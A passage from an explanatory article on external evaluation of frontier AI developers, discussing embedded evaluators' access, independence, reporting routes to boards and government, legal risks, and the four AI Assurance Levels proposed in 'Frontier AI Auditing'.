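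Most of these checks require knowledge of how a developer trains and manages its models, not of virology, so the people who do them may be unable to judge whether a model's laboratory advice is dangerous. Developers would therefore need to admit biologists as well, perhaps for a few weeks around each major release. Charnock and colleagues also suggest combining several evaluation organisations when none has all the necessary skills.

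### The terms an embedded evaluator needs

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on terms before work begins. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. Developers should grant requests for further information by default and explain any refusal. This is better than a fixed list of documents because evaluators rarely know in advance what they will need.

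They also want the assessment to be continuous. Occasional reviews are easier to arrange, but a developer may agree to one only when it expects a good result, and it can prepare for visits that follow a fixed schedule. Unannounced visits would show more of its normal practice, although arranging security and staff at short notice could be costly.

Continuous work requires many more evaluators. If five developers each hosted two, as every American nuclear plant does, ten people would have to work on site full time in a field already short of staff. For biology, visits timed to major releases seem a reasonable compromise, because a developer's question sets and criteria change less often than its internal software.

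People who share an office with a developer's staff for months may also become less willing to criticize them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, restricting later jobs at the developer or its competitors, and having colleagues who work off site review the findings. Off-site review is probably the easiest to introduce immediately, because rotation means losing someone who has only just learned how the company's systems work, and job restrictions make recruitment harder.

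The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every three months. Evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions, in line with AEF-1. The developer would publish its own response, with a schedule for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. This might attract reluctant companies, but it would let them suppress the findings the public most needs. The paper's final recommendation is that developers should not be able to block publication.

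Serious findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. In this proposal, evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then, if a serious problem remains, to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to government, but expect it will be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary. For a biological risk, that route seems essential. If evaluators believed a company was about to release a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, a quarterly report would come too late. Their contract should at least guarantee that they can warn the authorities.

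Developers have reason to worry about the legal consequences of hosting evaluators. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise demand an evaluator's notes. A company that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk. A law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

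### How much assurance an audit gives

Even a company that hosts evaluators can claim more than their work supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with considerable reliance on what the company tells them | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
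| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol seem closest to AAL-1, because they covered one model and SecureBio had to trust OpenAI about which checkpoint it received. METR's work at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 because METR could test internal systems directly, but the work covered too little of the company to reach that level. Illinois law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires an annual audit but doesn't specify a level of assurance, so two developers could meet the requirement with audits of very different depth.

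The levels mainly describe how far auditors can trust their evidence, not whether a test predicts real harm. An auditor with complete access could confirm that a developer had run a biology test correctly, even if the result revealed almost nothing because every recent model scored near the maximum. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also asks auditors to choose their own measures, rather than only confirm the developer's chosen tests, and to check that their tests reflect real conditions.

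Several people who worked on the proposal belong to METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from it. But the proposal also includes an independent nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This could give government institutes a clearer role. They could use their own secret questions to repeat a sample of private evaluators' biology tests, much as the independent engineers repeated a sample of the pollution readings in Gujarat.

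*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, a finding that a model cannot design a dangerous pathogen might lapse when its developer connects the model to new protein-design software.
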